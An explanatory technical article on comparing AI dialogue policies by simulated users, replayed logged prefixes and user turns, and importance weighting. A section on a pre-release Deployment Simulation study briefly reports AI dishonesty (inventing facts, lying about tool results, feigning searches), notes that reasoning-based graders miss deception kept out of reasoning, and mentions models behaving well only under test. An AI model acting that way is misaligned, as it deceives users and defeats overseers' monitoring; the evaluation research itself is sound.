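# Simulated users and replayed contexts for comparing dialogue policies under matched conditions

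## Why two dialogue policies never face the same conversation

Simulated users and replayed contexts are two ways to compare AI assistants in conversation. A simulated user is a program, now usually a language model with a goal and some instructions, that writes the user's side of a conversation in response to the assistant. A replayed context is part of a logged conversation that an evaluator gives to a new assistant to see how it would have replied. Developers use both to decide which of two assistants serves people better and to produce scores for training the next one. They need these methods because what a user writes depends on what the assistant has just written, so two assistants that start from the same request soon end up in different conversations.

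A dialogue policy is the rule that chooses an assistant's next reply from the conversation so far. The term comes from older systems built from separate modules. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes a typical design in which one module worked out what the user meant, another tracked the state of the dialogue, the policy picked the next action, and a last module put the action into words. In a present-day assistant, one language model usually does all of this, so "policy" here means the whole model together with its instructions. A prefix is the conversation up to a given point, including the turns of both sides. A policy takes a prefix and assigns a probability to every possible reply.

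Suppose a customer has two flights booked, one on Tuesday and one on Friday, and writes that they need to fly a day later than planned. Policy A asks whether the customer means one of these two bookings. The customer answers, "Yes, the Tuesday one", and A moves that flight to Wednesday. Given the same request, Policy B guesses that the customer means the Friday flight and reports that it has moved the booking to Saturday.

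An evaluator who has only A's conversation cannot tell what would happen next under B. The logged turn "Yes, the Tuesday one" answers a question that B never asked. Placed after B's message, it makes no sense, and a careless reader could take it for consent. The real customer would probably have protested, or might have skimmed the message, seen the word "moved" and closed the window.

### The user as part of the environment

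What the evaluator wants to know is the expected outcome of a policy over conversations with real users:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big],\qquad \tau \text{ a conversation between } \pi \text{ and a real user.}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $R(\tau)$ scores the whole conversation. The score can be 1 if the policy moved the right flight and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues describe common alternatives, such as adding a point on the last turn for success or subtracting one for failure, and subtracting a point for every turn so that shorter dialogues score higher. Policy A is better than policy B if $V(A)>V(B)$.

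To see why this is hard to measure, write the conversation as alternating user messages $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and replies $a_1, a_2, \dots$. In the notation of Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, the prefix before reply $t$ is $s_t=(x_1,a_1,\dots,x_t)$, and the user's next message is a random draw from $P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$. This is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards: the prefix is the state, the reply is the action, and the user supplies the transition function, the rule that produces the next state. The probability of a whole conversation is then

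$$\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)=P_0(x_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(x_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution of opening requests.

Replace A with B, and only the factors $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ change. The customers, and so $P_0$ and $P$, stay as they were. It is tempting to conclude that everything except the policy already matches. But $P$ takes the prefix and the latest reply as inputs, and these contain everything the assistant has written so far. After the first reply that differs, the two sets of users are answering different messages, the second reply starts from a different prefix, and the difference carries through to the end. Only the opening request has the same distribution under both policies. (Even that fails once people know an assistant well enough to phrase their requests to suit it.)

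Some invented numbers show how much hangs on $P$. Suppose B's guess is right for 80% of the customers who send this request. Let $q$ be the share of customers who give up when the assistant answers with a question, and let $c$ be the share of wrongly served customers who notice the mistake and get it corrected. If nothing else goes wrong,

$$V(A)=1-q,\qquad V(B)=0.8+0.2\,c.$$

With $q=0.1$ and $c=0.5$, the two policies tie at 0.9. A wins if customers are more patient than that (lower $q$), and B wins if they are more attentive (higher $c$). An evaluator with 10,000 of A's logged conversations can estimate $q$ well. The evaluator can also roughly estimate how often B would have guessed right, since most customers went on to name their booking. But the log contains no evidence about $c$, because no customer in it received a wrong guess.

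A bigger log from A would not help. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) raises the same objection to learning dialogue policies from a fixed collection of recordings, because nobody can estimate what follows a combination of state and action that never occurred. It cites one system with on the order of $10^{87}$ possible dialogue states, at a time when annotated collections typically held around a thousand dialogues. Jiang and colleagues encounter the same problem with language models. If the logged policy nearly always gives the same reply in a given state, an estimate fitted to its logs is reliable only for that reply and a few others. They suggest collecting data with a deliberately more varied policy, which in the flight example would sometimes ask and sometimes guess. The estimates then need a statistical correction because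 the logs no longer come from the policy under study.

### Programs that play the user

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems, the automated telephone services that booked flights and cinema tickets, faced this problem decades ago and replaced the user with a program. Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed the first statistical version in 1997, for both evaluating and training dialogue systems. As Schatzmann and colleagues describe it, their model worked with intentions ("give destination") rather than words, and it chose the user's next act based only on the system's last one, with probabilities estimated from recorded dialogues. The simulated user had no goal and no memory, so it could say it was flying from New York and then, when the system asked for a destination, name New York. Konrad Scheffler and Steve Young corrected this by giving the simulated user a goal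 that stayed the same for the whole dialogue, though someone had to map out the possible paths through the conversation in advance.

Later simulators kept the fixed goal and added an agenda, a stack of things the user still means to bring up. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) built one for cinema bookings in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*. Before each dialogue, the simulator draws a goal from a file compiled from 280 annotated conversations. The goal lists what the user knows (the film, the day, the number of tickets) and what the user wants to find out. The dialogue succeeds only if the assistant answers all the user's questions and books the right tickets within a maximum number of turns.

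Language models made most of the handwritten rules unnecessary. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), most existing work prompts an assistant model to play the user, with an instruction such as "You are a user chatting with an AI assistant". The paper instead proposes training models specifically to write user turns. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) starts with such a model and then applies reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to the task and sounding natural.

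In the notation above, all of these programs replace the real transition function $P$ with an artificial one, $\hat P$. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains assistants against a learned simulator, makes this substitution explicit. The simulator stays frozen, and the assistant, simulator and task environment jointly determine the distribution of conversations. The result is $\hat V(\pi)$, the expected outcome with the simulated user. An evaluator can use it to compare policies $A$ and $B$ with real users only to the extent that $\hat V(A)-\hat V(B)$ has the same sign as $V(A)-V(B)$, and preferably a similar size.

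### What a human judgement leaves out

The problem affects training as well as testing, because assistants learn partly from human judgements through a reward model. The reward model is trained on those judgements to score assistant behaviour, and its scores are the training signal for the policy. In the usual method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred reply the higher score. The standard assumption is that a person prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$ after prompt $x$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A judge model, a language model that scores conversations in place of a human rater, can supply the comparisons more cheaply.

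This recipe avoids the problem by limiting the conversation to a single reply. Lambert points out that standard training of this kind typically has no state transition, because the prompts come from a dataset and a reply does not affect the next prompt. Two policies can therefore face exactly the same prompts.

For a request like the customer's, though, a single reply is too little to judge. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue this with a similar case in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. A chatbot should usually answer a query directly, but when it lacks the information to answer well, asking a question may be better. A rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next. The researchers therefore collect preferences between two complete conversations that start from the same context. In their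 test, a teacher model guided a student, also a language model, through a topic, and training on whole-conversation preferences clearly beat training on single turns.

It is not clear that a human user could ever have the same conversation with two policies. If a customer gives a conversation with policy A four stars out of five, the rating is evidence about A, but it does not show how that customer would have fared with policy B. No experiment can observe both outcomes, a limit that statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Asking the customer to start again with B does not solve this, because they have now learned that the airline needs to know which booking they mean. They write "move my Tuesday flight" straight away, and B never has to guess. A reward model trained on such second attempts would rate B's handling of the request highly. Schatzmann and colleagues also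 list the order in which people try different strategies as one of the subtle influences that can bias a user test.

Random assignment solves the problem on average. If half the customers go to A and half to B, the difference in mean outcome estimates $V(A)-V(B)$ with no matching and no simulator. This is the A/B test, the benchmark for the cheaper methods. However, it takes days or weeks, according to Jiang and colleagues, and it exposes real customers to whichever policy is worse. Testing on paid volunteers avoids that risk, but Gao and colleagues warn that such studies usually have too few participants to detect small differences and can compare only a handful of systems. Random assignment also yields no matched pairs, so a reward model that learns from comparisons would have to compare conversations with different customers who wanted different things.

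### Three degrees of matching

Evaluators therefore look for matched conditions, in which two policies face the same context, user goal, user behaviour rules or random draws. This lets them attribute differences in outcome to the policies. They can hold more or less of the conversation fixed, and each choice has drawbacks.

In prefix replay, each policy receives the same logged conversation up to some point and writes only the next reply. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences for training reward models, has two models respond to the same context and asks annotators to judge only the last assistant turn. No other method gives both models identical text, but the evaluator doesn't see how the conversation would continue. A rater comparing A's question with B's guess has to imagine how many customers would leave after the question and how many would catch the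 error in the guess, so the values of $q$ and $c$ are the rater's own estimates. The prefix also comes from whatever policy produced the log, and A and B might never have led a conversation to that point.

An evaluator can get a whole conversation by holding only the user's words fixed. User-turn replay feeds a policy the logged user turns in order, while the policy writes all the assistant turns. This is inexpensive and repeatable, and a real person wrote every user turn. But it replaces $P(x_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ with a fixed list that the assistant's replies cannot change. "Yes, the Tuesday one" still follows B's announcement, and from then on the test measures how B copes with a customer who ignores what it says.

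The loosest arrangement fixes the user's goal and rules of behaviour but lets the wording adapt to the assistant. For example, the evaluator might run the same simulated user against both policies, with instructions to get a Tuesday flight moved to Wednesday and not to mention the day unless the assistant asks or gets it wrong. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* also uses a goal that states what the user wants without scripting individual turns, and the conversation runs until the simulated user ends it or it reaches a turn limit. The two conversations may differ in every word after the opening request, but they still match in a useful sense because the same goal and rules governed the user in both. Unlike a real customer, the simulated user can also start the second conversation with no memory of the first.

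In exchange, the evaluator no longer observes real people, and $q$ and $c$ become properties of the simulator. A simulated customer that reads every message to the end and always objects to a mistake sets $c$ to 1. If it also gives up on questions as often as real customers do, B beats A by 1.0 to 0.9, regardless of how many real customers would have closed the window without correcting the mistake and missed their flight.

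## Regenerating one reply from a logged conversation

Prefix replay matches two policies most closely, but it stops after one reply. (A simulated user could carry on from there, but the result would then depend on the simulator.)

An evaluator draws user messages at random from a log. For each one, the evaluator keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest, including the old assistant's reply. Each candidate policy receives this prefix and writes a reply. A human rater, a judge model or a fixed rule then scores the replies to the same prefix against each other. The comparison is paired, meaning that the evaluator analyses the difference between policies within each prefix, so a hard request that lowers both policies' scores does not obscure that difference.

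For policies $A$ and $B$, the average difference estimates

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A(\cdot\mid s)}\,g(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim B(\cdot\mid s)}\,g(s,a)\Big],$$

where $g$ scores a single reply and $d_{\text{old}}$ is the mix of prefixes that the old policy and its users produced together. In words, $\Delta$ is the effect of swapping one reply, averaged over situations that the old policy led people into. (Drawing messages rather than conversations also gives long conversations more weight.)

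The mix of prefixes can greatly affect the measured error rate, as in the flight example. Suppose the airline has logged 1,000 conversations with policy A, which asks which booking the customer means, and wants to know how often policy B, which guesses, would give a wrong reply. As before, 100 customers left after A's question and 900 answered it, so the log holds 1,900 user messages. B guesses wrong on 200 of the 1,000 opening requests. In the other 900 prefixes, the customer has already named the booking, and B gets them all right. B's error rate under replay is therefore 200 in 1,900, or 10.5%.

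But if the airline released B, no customer would reach those 900 easy prefixes. B would write 1,000 first replies, 200 of them wrong, and then 100 more to the customers who noticed the mistake. Even if all 100 of those later replies were correct, its error rate would be 200 in 1,100, or 18.2%.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published a large test of prefix replay called Deployment Simulation, which aims to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, held with four successive reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they cut conversations with GPT-5.2 after a user message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply.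 A grader based on GPT-5 checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. After the release, the team ran the same grader on about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. No one on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so it could not fit the new forecasts to them. The main results use this second set. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team did the whole exercise in retrospect.

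The best-known result concerns predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour becomes more or less common with the new model. Where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). A baseline called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right (54%). The 13 cases pool three releases, and only four concern GPT-5.4. All are disallowed content, because the baseline has no prompts for the other categories. Three of the baseline's six misses were ties rather than wrong predictions, because no model gave an unsafe reply to its extremism prompts. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the baseline in 7. With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 and the baseline in 16.

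A cruder baseline, which assumes that each rate will stay where it was under the previous model, was harder to beat. The team's primary hypothesis was that Deployment Simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than this baseline, and the data did not support it. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. Williams and colleagues point out that it had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories that moved by at least a factor of 1.5. That comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of those categories. Nobody knows before a release which categories will move that much.

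The forecasts were still useful as rough estimates of the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies typically meant a real rate of about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

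To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.4's own conversations have the right prefixes, so any error that remains there must come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live product, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So using another model's prefixes, the problem that made B's error rate come out at 10.5% instead of 18.2%, did cause errors here, but they were fairly small. This is encouraging for comparing successive versions of a model, but it is much weaker evidence about two policies that steer conversations differently. Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

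Tool use is the hardest part of the live product to copy. A coding assistant may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. With a bare simulator, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool calls and read-only network services. Being able to reuse tool results from the original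 session was a big advantage for the simulator, but Williams and colleagues note that this helps less when the new model approaches the task very differently.

The method also has limits unrelated to tools. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so testers still have to search deliberately for rare disasters. The graders for dishonesty also read the model's written reasoning and would miss deception that the model kept out of that reasoning. The method examines only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, which makes sense when the target is the share of bad replies. That result is less reassuring for an evaluator who wants to know whether customers end up on the right flight.

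Regenerating a reply from a logged conversation gives the tested model a realistic context. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional test items as tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore have fewer chances to do so in this setup.

### Replaying public conversations

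Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to the publication of their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

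Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by their rates on WildChat and in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is useful for a first impression but too weak for choosing between two similar models. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to long tasks with tools than in the other categories. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

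Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies each answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then asked GPT-5.4 whether anything in each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in long artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. Surprisingly, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. Single replies to everyday requests may therefore reveal something general about how a model behaves. Sheahan and Carroll also consider that ordinary failings, such as made-up facts, may drive both scores, and they do not know which explanation is right.

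### Who wrote the earlier replies

A WildChat prefix contains replies by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the new model has to continue as if it had written them. This can change the result, because a language model's output depends on everything in the conversation, including the replies attributed to it.

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, measured the effect using long conversations in Chinese. Each ends in a request that a model can answer well only if it has kept track of what came before. In one task, the user mentions a cat early on and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home, so the model must avoid lilies, which are poisonous to cats. The researchers gave 17 models the same tasks with three kinds of history. In the first, the model had written the earlier assistant replies itself. In the second, GPT-5.5 had written them. The third contained only the user's messages.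 The scores below are averages over the 17 models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Model's own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No assistant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a casual early remark | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Tracking details that the user keeps revising | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Holding back until a formal condition is met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

GPT-5.5's replies helped with the first task, apparently because they turned a passing remark about a cat into an explicit rule about pet-safe plants. In the second task, deleting the assistant's replies helped just as much as replacing them. Ye and colleagues conclude that models' own outdated summaries mislead them, because a summary of a plan stays in the conversation after the user changes the plan. The history made little difference to the third task, where models tend to act too early even when the rule is plain.

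Replaying another model's replies can hide differences that real users would notice. On the second task, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Kimi K2.5 by 73.5 to 43.0 when each model continued from its own earlier replies. When both continued from GPT-5.5's replies instead, the gap narrowed, with scores of 80.5 and 73.0. Replay can even reverse a ranking. On the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by 78.6 to 70.2 with its own history but lost by 66.3 to 71.9 with GPT-5.5's. These are single runs scored by a single judge model, so the reversal could be partly luck. But GPT-5.5 was continuing text like its own, while Gemini was continuing a competitor's. An evaluator who replays the current assistant's logs gives that assistant the same advantage over any challenger.

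People can write the earlier replies too. For *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote 109 conversations in which an assistant calls software functions, for example to book travel. At each point where the assistant should call a function, a model sees the human-written conversation so far, including the correct earlier calls, and produces the next call. In real use, the context would instead contain the model's own earlier calls, including its mistakes. Alkhouli and colleagues warn that showing the correct calls can inflate scores on later turns, because the model can copy their style and learn which call usually follows which. They suspect this is why Llama 3.1 405B seemed to improve as conversations got longer.

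An evaluator with logs from both policies can at least check for this by running each policy on prefixes from both sets of logs. If the winner changes with the source of the prefixes, the test is partly measuring which policy produced the earlier turns.

### Why good replies do not add up to a good conversation

It would be convenient if an evaluator could score each reply separately and add up the results. A standard identity in reinforcement learning shows what that would take. Let $Q_B(s,a)$ be the expected outcome of the whole conversation if reply $a$ follows prefix $s$ and policy B writes every later reply. Let $V_B(s)$ be the expected outcome if B writes the reply to $s$ as well. Then

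$$V(A)-V(B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim A}\Big[\sum_t \big(Q_B(s_t,a_t)-V_B(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

So single-reply differences do add up if the prefixes come from A's own conversations and each reply's score reflects how the conversation will end. The first condition holds if A produced the log. The second is harder to meet because $Q_B$ depends on what users do next.

In the flight example with $q=0.1$ and $c=0.5$, A and B each get 90% of customers onto the right flight. When the opening request is replayed, B completes the change correctly 80% of the time and makes a mistake 20% of the time, while A only asks a question and so does neither. B wins under a rule that rewards correctly completed changes, and A wins under one that counts mistakes. On the later prefixes in A's log, the customer has already named the booking, and the two policies do equally well. Depending on the rule, replay can make either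 policy look clearly better, although customers would be equally well off with both.

### Reweighting whole conversations

There is a way to estimate a policy's value from complete logged conversations without guessing what users would do. It is called importance weighting, and it counts a logged conversation more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. The weight of a conversation is

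$$w(\tau)=\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_{\text{new}})}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_{\text{old}})}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The users' probabilities cancel between the numerator and denominator of $w(\tau)$, so the evaluator needs no model of the user. The average of $w(\tau)R(\tau)$ over the log is an unbiased estimate of $V(\pi_{\text{new}})$, as long as the old policy had some chance of giving every reply that the new one might give. Policy A never guesses but B does, so A's log does not meet this condition for evaluating B.

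Even when the condition holds, multiplying the ratios makes the estimate noisy. Suppose the two policies differ only mildly, and the ratio at each turn is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. The average weight is 1, as it should be. The average squared weight, which governs how noisy the estimate is, is $(1.5^2+0.5^2)/2=1.25$ for one turn and, if the turns are independent, $1.25^{10}\approx 9.3$ after ten. Dividing the number of conversations by this figure gives roughly the effective sample size, a common measure of how much information remains. For a log of 1,000 dialogues, it is about 107 with ten turns each and about 12 with twenty. A few conversations dominate the average. After ten turns, about one in a thousand has a weight of 58, while a typical one has a weight of about 0.24.

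*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this problem the "curse of horizon". The data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which in practice restricts the method to new policies very close to the old one.

Language models usually differ much more than in this example, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a model's first attempts at competition mathematics problems with its second attempts after feedback. The logarithm of the probability ratio averaged 142 per solution, which corresponds to a ratio of more than $10^{61}$. The average per token was 0.13, and at that rate a reply of 100 tokens would have a ratio of around 400,000. Two models from different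 companies might easily differ as much, and with such weights the effective sample size can fall to a single conversation.

One option is to cap the weights. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that this reduces the noise but introduces bias, because the capped conversations are the ones most typical of the new policy. Another option is to compute one ratio per turn instead of one per token. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) uses such ratios to train language-model agents and finds that they do not keep training stable on their own.

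*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that avoids the product of ratios by weighting each logged action by how much more often the new policy would reach that situation and take that action than the logging policy would. This helps when many histories lead to the same situation, as when a robot can reach the same spot by several routes. In a dialogue, however, the situation is the entire prefix, which only one history can produce, so the exact ratio is again the product of all the ratios up to that point.

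Jiang, Dai and colleagues nevertheless applied this idea to dialogue, including a flight-booking task, in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021). They trained a network to estimate the ratios directly, so they did not need to know the old policy's probabilities. The network started from a pretrained language model that can recognise two differently worded conversations as similar. Their estimates matched human scores much better than earlier automatic methods did. Any gain over the plain product must come from the network's ability to recognise similar conversations, and they acknowledge that accurate estimates still require ratios that are not too large.

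Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead tried to learn $Q$ itself. Their evaluator uses a form of prefix replay. It takes a conversation between two people up to some point, replaces the next reply with the tested system's, and predicts whether the dialogue will succeed. Its predictions correlated at 0.755 with success rates among paid users, but across only four systems. The predicted success rates all lay between 49% and 52%, while the real ones ranged from 55% to 91%. The evaluator identified the one outstanding system but was not much help with the other three. For example, the system it ranked last came second with people.

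Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a health coach that seven students used over several days, rating 280 of its replies. They weighted each reply by two choices rather than by its full text: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. This kept the ratios manageable, and a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of them. They multiplied ratios only within a turn, and they state that they do not claim an unbiased value for long conversations. Like prefix replay, their method therefore estimates how good a different choice would be at a given point in conversations that the existing coach has shaped. The estimates would not show whether constant tool use gradually wore people out.

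On the researchers' combined score, always using a tool scored 0.30 and never using one scored 0.04, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Always using a tool did worse on both of the separately reported components, tool results and user satisfaction, so its higher combined score depends on how the researchers weighted these for different users. Constant tool use also seemed to harm people with low health literacy and high confidence, but the seven students were divided into four such groups, so that finding is based on a handful of people at most. The coach had not recorded the probabilities of its choices, so the researchers had to estimate them.

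## Replaying logged user turns through a whole conversation

User-turn replay tests a new policy over a whole conversation, whereas prefix replay tests only a single reply. The new policy sees the logged user messages and its own earlier replies, but none of the old assistant's. This method needs neither a simulated user nor importance weights, which are unstable.

In a live conversation, the user's next message is a draw from $P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$, which depends on the policy's replies. Under replay, only the policy responds. If $x^*_1,\dots,x^*_T$ are the logged user messages, then

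$$x_t=x^*_t,\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x^*_1,a_1,\dots,x^*_t).$$

Replay also fixes the number of turns. If the logged customer left after two messages, the new policy gets two messages, however well or badly it is doing.

In the airline's log of 1,000 conversations with policy A, the second user turn, "Yes, the Tuesday one", makes no sense as a reply to policy B if B has just moved the Friday flight. As before, 900 customers answered A's question and 100 left. Suppose B guesses the right booking for 80% of each group. In 720 of the 900 answered conversations, the logged turn confirms what B has done. In the other 180, it names the right booking immediately after B's mistake. If B takes this as a correction and repairs the booking, it succeeds in all 900, plus 80 of the conversations in which the customer left, for a success rate of 98%. If B takes "Yes" as approval and does nothing, its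 rate is 80%. With real customers, half of whom notice a wrong booking, the rate is 90%. The test result therefore depends on how B interprets an answer to a question it didn't ask.

Replaying B's log to A gives a much worse result, with a success rate for A of 10% instead of 90%. When B guessed right, the customer only said thanks, so A's question goes unanswered. Only the 100 customers who corrected B happen to name the booking A asks about. Running each policy on both logs is a useful check for prefix replay, but it would not reveal this problem if B is good at reading corrections. B would win by 98% to 90% on A's log and by 90% to 10% on its own log, although real customers do equally well with either policy.

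### Questions that no longer fit

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) measured how often logged turns break in this way and whether this affects rankings. The study used QuAC, a collection of conversations in which one person asks questions about a passage they cannot see and another answers from it. It tested four question-answering models, BERT, GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD, each of which either selects a stretch of the passage as its answer or marks the question as unanswerable from the passage. Annotators asked these models 15,059 questions across 1,446 live conversations, and several people checked each answer against the passage.

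The usual test at the time gave the model the logged questions and the human answers to the earlier ones, then scored only its next answer, which amounts to prefix replay at every turn. Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues had already objected in *Do not let the history haunt you* (2020) that a model in real use is never given the correct earlier answers. When they had models rely on their own earlier answers instead, errors compounded and lowered scores significantly.

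That change turns the test into user-turn replay, and it creates a new problem. Li and colleagues read through 100 conversations replayed with ExCorD, the best of the four models, and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid:

- In 44.0% of the invalid questions, a reference had lost its object. The logged answerer named a band's first song, "Punch in the Face", and the questioner asked, "How did it fare?" The model had found no song, so "it" referred to nothing.
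- Another 39.1% did not fit the conversation. One question mentions Billy Graham's mumps, which the model's answer had left out.
- In the remaining 16.9%, the question still made sense but its correct answer had changed. "This change in crew" meant one musician's return after the original answer and another's departure after the model's.

Model errors explain only part of this. Among the questions with a lost reference, 39.8% followed a wrong answer, but 37.0% followed a correct answer to an open question such as "Are there any other interesting aspects?", for which the model had simply chosen a different fact. Replay can thus disrupt a conversation because a policy is different, without its being worse. The damage also adds up. QuAC conversations have about seven questions each, and if each question broke independently with a probability of 23%, only about one conversation in six would survive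 intact. (Breaks probably cluster, so the true share should be higher.)

The table compares the models under live conversation and three kinds of automatic scoring. People's scores are percentages of correct answers. The automatic scores measure word overlap with the logged answers, so only the models' ranking can be compared between the first row and the others.

| How the models were scored | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
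|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations with people | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Logged questions, original answers as history | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Logged questions, model's own answers as history | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| The same, with broken questions rewritten | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |

People ranked BERT above GraphFlow, but scoring with the original history reversed that order. Replaying the logged user turns unchanged restored the human ranking, even though some of the questions no longer made sense. Keeping a policy's own earlier answers in the history can therefore matter more for the ranking than keeping every user turn sensible.

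The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it rests on one pair of models. With roughly 3,700 questions per model, a gap of 1.6 points is close to the largest that chance would plausibly produce. The human ranking also depended on people adapting to the models. BERT declined to answer 42.3% of questions, compared with 14.7% for GraphFlow. Li and colleagues suggest that GraphFlow's answers, right or wrong, gave people more to follow up. People then asked BERT more questions that could not be answered from the passage (34.6%, compared with 20.6% for GraphFlow), and BERT was very good at recognising these.

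GraphFlow was right on 83.2% of answerable questions and BERT on 75.9%. On unanswerable questions, GraphFlow was right 72.5% of the time and BERT 95.2%. In the logged conversations, 20.2% of questions are unanswerable. With that mix and the same accuracy on each type, GraphFlow would have scored 81.0% overall and BERT 79.8%. BERT's lead came from the different questions people asked it, and replay cannot reproduce that difference. It is debatable whether the difference should count in BERT's favour, since a model that says little may lead people to ask questions it can safely decline.

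### Repairing the match between log and reply

Li and colleagues tried to fix the broken questions by rewriting them. They use a program to work out what words such as "it" or "this song" refer to, once with the original answers as history and once with the model's own. If the two results differ, the method replaces the words with the name they originally stood for. In "How did it fare?", for example, "it" becomes "Punch in the Face".

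In a manual check, 72% of the questions the method flagged were really invalid, and it flagged 72% of all the invalid ones. Of the questions it flagged correctly, it rewrote 68% correctly, so it repaired about half of those that needed it. Plain replay already ranked the four models correctly, and the method did not change their order. For most pairs of models, the method improved agreement with people about which model had done better on a given passage. This agreement stayed below 70% for every pair, compared with about 50% for guessing. Plain replay agreed better with people on comparisons of GraphFlow with either HAM or ExCorD.

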